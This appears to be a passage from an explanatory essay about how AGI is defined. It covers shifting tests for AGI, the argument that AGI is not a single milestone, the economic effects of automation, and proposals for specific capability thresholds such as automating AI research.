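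Both sides have changed their tests for AGI. Many definitions dropped physical tasks while robots were struggling with them, and Huang's standard of a short-lived app is far easier to meet than anything Gubrud or Goertzel had in mind. A new test is more convincing if the critic explains what the old one failed to measure and names the new one before any system has passed it. ARC Prize did nearly this when it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, and Marcus and Brundage did it with their list. The claim that "there will always be something it can't do" isn't a test, because no result could count against it.

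### Naming the milestone instead

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think the search for a line is a mistake. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects. Reaching AGI would not be an unmistakable event like a nuclear test, and declaring it would give businesses and governments little guidance on what to do next, because the economic effects depend on years of new products, changed procedures and adoption.

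The events of September fit their argument well. Huang's and Brockman's declarations did not make Astra any better at the office work it still got wrong. But gradual progress in ability can still have abrupt effects. If AI's work needs no checking, a person who hands over 90 per cent of her job can be ten times as productive, and one who hands over 99 per cent can be 100 times as productive. Once she is no longer needed, her time stops being a limit, and the employer can run as many copies of the AI as the available computers allow. Slow adoption would soften these effects, though probably less inside an AI company that is automating its own research.

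Todd gives a similar reason for caring about the human level. An AI that can do less than a person remains a tool, while one that can do nearly everything is more like an addition to the workforce. He also worries that if people call today's systems AGI, they will conclude that AGI doesn't change much and be unprepared for systems that do.

His solution is to name the specific ability that matters. His list includes automating AI research, automating most remote work, and an AI economy that can make its own chips, solar panels and software. The last is probably much further off. AI Futures follows its Automated Coder with a system that fully automates AI research, and then one at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These thresholds may be reached at different times, which a single date for AGI would hide. For example, a system might automate AI research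 while still being unable to do most other jobs.

Specific thresholds have drawbacks too. "Fully", "most" and "virtually all" are still vague, so each threshold needs its own *T*, *q* and *r*. A long list of thresholds also lets a company advertise whichever one it has just passed. Some alternatives avoid listing abilities but give little warning. Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI", for example, means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and people might recognise it only after the change was well under way. Hardly anyone searches for any of these terms, so a politician or journalist who avoids saying "AGI" may lose most of the audience.

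The lack of an exact line matters less to an employer, because she can set a threshold for one piece of work. She might hand over the monthly invoices once a system gets at least 199 out of 200 right, never pays one without permission, and needs no more than an hour of her time. She could test that in a few months with her own records. She would need a different test before letting the system negotiate with suppliers.
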